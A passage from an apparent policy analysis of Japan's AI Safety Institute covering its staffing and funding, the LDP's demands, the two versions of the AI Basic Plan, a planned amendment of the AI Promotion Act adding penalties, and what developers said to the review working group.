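Meanwhile, the Institute can test models that are already public, which does not require early access. It has assessed how well some of them develop code for cyberattacks. On a 16-point scale, GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to the Institute. However, attackers may already have a model by the time the Institute has results.

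### The summit and Japan's position

The government also wants to host one of the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. Takaichi asked ministries in December 2025 to arrange one as early as possible. Switzerland had already claimed 2027, so the Cabinet Office aimed for 2028 or later and noted that other countries might also want to host. It hoped a summit would attract investment and win more support for the Hiroshima AI Process. The budget, host city and agenda were still undecided.

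Japan sent only parliamentary vice-ministers in person to the first three summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, although Prime Minister Kishida joined the British one online and sent a video message to the Korean one. In January 2026, the Institute and the Cabinet Office hosted a smaller event for safety institutes, large technology companies and startups, which the Institute announced in its *Notice of the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI*. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Takaichi repeated the aim of an early summit at a French-hosted meeting on 9 November. This time she spoke of AI's use in cyberattacks and the loss of control over it.

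It is less clear what Japan would argue for at a summit. When the Cabinet Office consulted officials and research bodies about the Institute in March 2026, one participant, whom its record does not name, was concerned that there was no forum for considering Japan's international position. In its draft plan the following month, the Cabinet Office said only that it would consider a policy on international cooperation in consultation with the ministries. The Institute can discuss test methods with foreign colleagues, but ministers must decide whether to press Washington for early access and what to offer in return.

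## Plans to enlarge the Institute's staff, budget and legal role

On 19 December 2025 Takaichi told the Headquarters that the Institute needed drastic strengthening and should grow to 200 people, on a par with Britain's institute. The same day, a committee of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which she leads, asked for 60. Four days later the cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan, which committed the government to immediately doubling the Institute's staff of about 30.

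### Staff

In its draft plan of April 2026, the Cabinet Office set goals of 60 staff for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 for fiscal 2028. Takaichi gave no date for reaching 200, and the Cabinet Office's roadmap stops at 100.

The Institute had 31 people in April, about the same as when the cabinet made its decision four months earlier. That count includes staff shared with other bodies. The LDP and the Cabinet Office both measured growth from a baseline of about 30, so the Institute could reach a headcount of 60 with many part-timers.

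The Cabinet Office hoped to get 13 of the extra people from the ministries, on secondments of one to two years starting between April and July 2026. It wanted five of them to work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on administration, three on security, one on liaison with foreign institutes and one on surveys of how people use and misuse AI. Even if all 13 came and nobody left, the Institute would have only 44 people. It would have to recruit the rest, mainly researchers and engineers, and they would have to do most of the testing, since none of the 13 posts is for running tests on models. Officials on short postings may leave soon after they have learned the work.

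The Cabinet Office compared the Institute with its British and American counterparts, using figures from different years:

| Body | Staff | Staffing goal | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31, including shared staff (April 2026) | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 in fiscal 2028, 200 with no date | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024 supplementary budget); ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025 supplementary budget) |
| United Kingdom | More than 200, including 90 specialists (September 2025) | 300 | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion |
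| United States | About 30 (2024) | 80 | $10 million, about ¥1.5 billion (2024) |

The Cabinet Office concluded that Japan had overwhelmingly fewer people and less money than the United States or Britain. Its staffing figures support this only for Britain. The American institute had about 30 people in 2024, when it secured early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it had the advantage of being part of the developers' own government. Britain's institute, like Japan's, lacks that advantage. It has built up a large technical staff and still gets early access, so it is probably the better model for Japan.

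### Money

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget gave the Institute's expansion a total of ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. The Cabinet Office listed four uses:

- methods for evaluating AI, mainly for checking the safety of output in Japanese, which companies could also use
- a safety guideline and a checking tool for AI agents
- research by AIST on the safety of robots that work alongside people, leading to guidelines and international standards
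- studies on how to evaluate frontier models, agents and robots before release, as a step towards a dedicated test environment

The last item is closest to what the LDP and Takaichi wanted, but it pays for preparatory work. The Institute would still need computers, secure premises and people to run the tests.

According to METI's spending plan of January 2026, the Cabinet Office transfers part of the Institute's money to METI, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant. The Institute's office inside IPA then hires private contractors. By March 2027, METI expected one guide and one tool for the newest AI systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. It justified the spending partly by arguing that companies will invest more in AI systems they can trust.

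These products are useful but need updating, because benchmarks go out of date as models improve and companies may train their models on published questions. A supplementary budget can pay contractors to build a test, but it is a poor basis for offering an engineer a permanent job. In April the Cabinet Office had not yet worked out how to provide stable funding and intended to consider the matter by the end of spring. The sections on the Institute in the July 2026 Basic Plan contain no commitment to stable funding. The next obvious chance to provide it is the fiscal 2027 budget, since the cabinet normally approves the draft budget for the next fiscal year in late December.

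### The party's five demands

The LDP committee's *Urgent Proposal on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute* (2025) set two aims. Developers around the world should ask the Institute to evaluate frontier models before release, and the Institute should become better at assessing AI's use in cyberattack and defence. The committee made five demands, and the government has met them unevenly:

- **Expand the Institute to 60 people, with Britain's as the benchmark.** The government found the money, but the Institute had 31 people in April.
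- **Have every ministry second staff, and those concerned with digital policy send several.** The Cabinet Office asked only the ministries it considered necessary. It was still settling the 13 posts in April.
- **Let the Institute pay specialists more than civil servants.** The Cabinet Office's April plan includes better career prospects for researchers, but no measure on pay.
- **Make the Cabinet Office a co-overseer, with stable grants from it and METI.** The Cabinet Office was still studying both parts in April.
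- **Consider hosting an AI summit early.** The government has done this and adopted an early summit as policy, though it has yet to settle a date.

The demand on pay may matter most for the Institute's ability to test models. When the Cabinet Office's working group on the Basic Plan discussed the same problem in the spring, one member pointed out that companies train AI specialists and then lose them to employers who pay more. An institute tied to public-sector salaries would have the same trouble, and better career prospects are unlikely to make up for a large difference in pay.

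The Cabinet Office leads on AI policy but does not supervise IPA. Co-oversight is meant to fix this mismatch and requires a change in the law. It would give the Cabinet Office a formal say over the work it wants done and a clearer reason to pay for it. However, IPA already has two supervisors, and the Institute complains about its layers of governance. A third overseer would help only if the ministries also agreed on which of them could make a decision alone.

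### The task list and the "Japan model"

The Cabinet Office's April plan divides the Institute's future work into four tasks. The first is making "yardsticks" for AI, meaning guidelines, benchmarks and help with certification. The Institute would write guidelines for newer kinds of AI and extend its industry benchmarks from healthcare and robotics to finance and education. The Cabinet Office was also considering guidelines that AI systems could read, similar to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles.

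The Institute would next evaluate AI directly, in a test environment built with IPA, NICT and other partners. It would check whether frontier models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. Testing would start with language models and move on to agents and robots. The Cabinet Office also planned to use Japan's security-clearance system to protect information. Developers would probably insist on such protection before sharing an unreleased model.

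The Institute would also collect and share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, including cases abroad that normal reporting channels miss. It would pass this information to the national cybersecurity office, the defence ministry and others. It would also support Article 16 inquiries and give officials technical information to help them stop the distribution of dangerous products. Its fourth task would be to lead international cooperation, for example by helping emerging economies develop their own expertise.

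This is a lot of work for 60 people, or even 100. In its roadmap, the Cabinet Office also assumes that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, will come into use during the period covered. According to *Toward Revision of the AI Basic Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office discussion paper, members of the working group repeatedly asked what the Institute could do with its resources and by when. One thought its role in national security should be limited to technical support. Another suggested that the Cabinet Office's AI office might have to take over explaining AI risks to the public. The roadmap sets out a timetable for the tasks but does not rank them, so it gives the Institute little help in deciding what to drop.

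The list is based on the "Japan model" that the Institute proposed in January. The Cabinet Office presented the model as taking the best parts of three foreign approaches. It said Britain and the United States build testing ability inside government, the EU relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source software and research communities. Under the model, Japanese companies would do their own testing with benchmarks they had written with the government, and the Institute would give technical help with drafting rules, including binding ones where necessary.

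This approach lets a small institute draw on companies' engineers, but it is less effective at finding unexpected dangers. If the government runs the same benchmark as the company, it can catch a false or careless result, but it will miss any danger that the benchmark's writers overlooked. To find such dangers, the Institute would need some private tests of its own and people with time to explore an AI model without a fixed list of questions.

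The model also depends on the partner institutes. The Cabinet Office proposed regular meetings with them and a survey of their work to find gaps that the Institute should fill. It was prepared to revise the partnership agreements if necessary. These steps are a sensible start, but they do not give the Institute authority over anyone's research.

### The two versions of the Basic Plan

The December 2025 plan called for the Institute's staff to double at once and set the scale of Britain's institute as the benchmark. By contrast, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that the government refused to set numerical targets in the same plan for public use of AI and for investment, because it thought this was too early.

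The July 2026 revision, published in English as the Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), omits the staffing target and the British benchmark from its passages on the Institute. The government now promises to "expand staffing" by recruiting people with technical expertise. It may have thought the April roadmap made a number unnecessary, although the roadmap is part of a Cabinet Office draft, and missing a target there would be less embarrassing than breaking a promise in a cabinet decision. The government also wrote that it had strengthened the Institute's functions, but acknowledged that more was needed.

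The July plan proposes more work for the Institute than the December version, which called for technical evaluation of AI models and wider checks on their security and appropriateness. It adds evaluation of frontier models to deter threats to national security, assessment of how well models perform in cybersecurity, and information sharing in a crisis. It also names the communications ministry among those responsible for strengthening the Institute.

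The most useful addition may be a commitment to set up mechanisms for using the Institute's evaluation results in laws, guidelines and the ministries' own operations. At present, no ministry has to respond when the Institute publishes a worrying result. The plan does not specify how the mechanisms would work or whether a ministry would have to explain why it ignored a finding.

### The planned amendment of the Act

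The July plan also committed the government to reviewing the AI Promotion Act. An expert committee under the Headquarters then formed a seven-member working group, which first met on 28 October. Its members include law professors, practising lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government outlined a draft bill on 27 November. The government had not yet finished the bill or submitted it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

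One reason for the change was that Article 16, which lets the government investigate and advise, had not always worked. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the working group's outline of 18 November recorded cases of companies not cooperating with Article 16 inquiries. The outline did not name the companies or the inquiries. These cases weaken the study group's earlier defence of a law without penalties, though it is hard to say how much without knowing how many companies refused.

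At the group's first meeting, members also pointed out that Article 16 covers cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so it may not allow the government to demand a report when serious harm is only threatened. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026) also reports that one member said industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

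Under the November outline, the new rules would apply to providers of highly capable AI, and only to certain risks. These are misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover everything else. The system would work in stages:

1. The provider has to take measures to keep its AI safe from these risks.
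2. It has to report serious harm, and the government can demand further information.
3. If the measures are inadequate, the government can recommend changes and then order them.
4. The provider faces penalties if it breaks its reporting duties or defies an order.

The working group calls these penalties "indirect". A company that released a model with poor safeguards would be fined only if it then withheld information or ignored an order to improve them. This gives companies a chance to correct mistakes and avoids punishing them under a vague standard of safety, but it could be slow in an emergency. Some members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the group's outline rejected direct penalties for developing or using AI.

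The 18 November outline gave no amounts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that the draft outlined nine days later includes on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for disobeying orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and American state laws such as California's allow civil penalties of up to $1 million. A fine of ¥100 million would mean little to the largest developers, but inspections, prison or a public dispute with the Japanese government might worry them more.

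Foreign services would fall under the law if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. Companies that build products on someone else's model would probably have lighter duties, because the group thought the original provider was better placed to make the model safe. It is less clear how Japan could enforce an order against a company with no staff or property there, or regulate a downloadable model whose developer nobody can identify.

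The government also has to decide how capable an AI system must be before the rules apply. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations, while California and some other American states use a threshold of 10^26. A member of the working group expected that models would need less computing to reach a given level of ability, and wanted the law to consider measured capabilities as well. Using both measures would be a better guide to danger, but it would require a body that can measure capabilities.

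### What the companies wanted

On 11 November the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' views on binding rules differed, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's description of their submissions.

Anthropic said voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested binding duties, including reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same evaluation and report, so that developers would not have to repeat the work for each government.

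Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed imposing duties on companies before they release their AI. It wanted incident reporting to fit with existing rules on cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those causing actual, serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to all providers, whatever their size or home country, including those that publish their models' weights.

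SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model developer, was mainly concerned about the burden on Japanese companies. It asked the government to demand only necessary information and to protect trade secrets. It argued that domestic providers would bear most of the burden if the rules did not cover services from foreign companies or servers.

Each company's position serves its own interests, but the arguments still matter. SB Intuitions is right that a law enforceable only at home would penalise Japanese developers without making foreign models safer. Google's narrow reporting rule would reduce paperwork, but it would also leave out near misses, which are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger. Google also opposes duties before release, which conflicts with the LDP's hope that the Institute will test frontier models early, unless developers continue to volunteer. Anthropic's proposal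 could save Japan from repeating foreign tests, but the Institute would still need enough expertise to judge whether a foreign evaluation was good and covered Japanese.

### A legal role for the Institute

The working group's first draft had no item on the Institute. The 18 November outline included an expanded role for the Institute among the matters the law should cover, but did not specify that role. If the bill includes this item, the Institute could gain an explicit place in the Act, which it now lacks.

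The rest of the outline suggests tasks the Institute could take on. Someone has to measure whether a model is capable enough to fall under the law, examine incident reports, and advise whether a provider's safety measures are adequate before the government orders changes. The Institute is the obvious candidate, and the work would also create a steady need for technical staff, which one-off budgets do not.

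It would also make the Institute part of enforcement, even if ministers signed the orders. Companies that now discuss their problems with it might become more guarded if its findings could lead to an order against them. Murakami's post at Sompo would become harder to defend.
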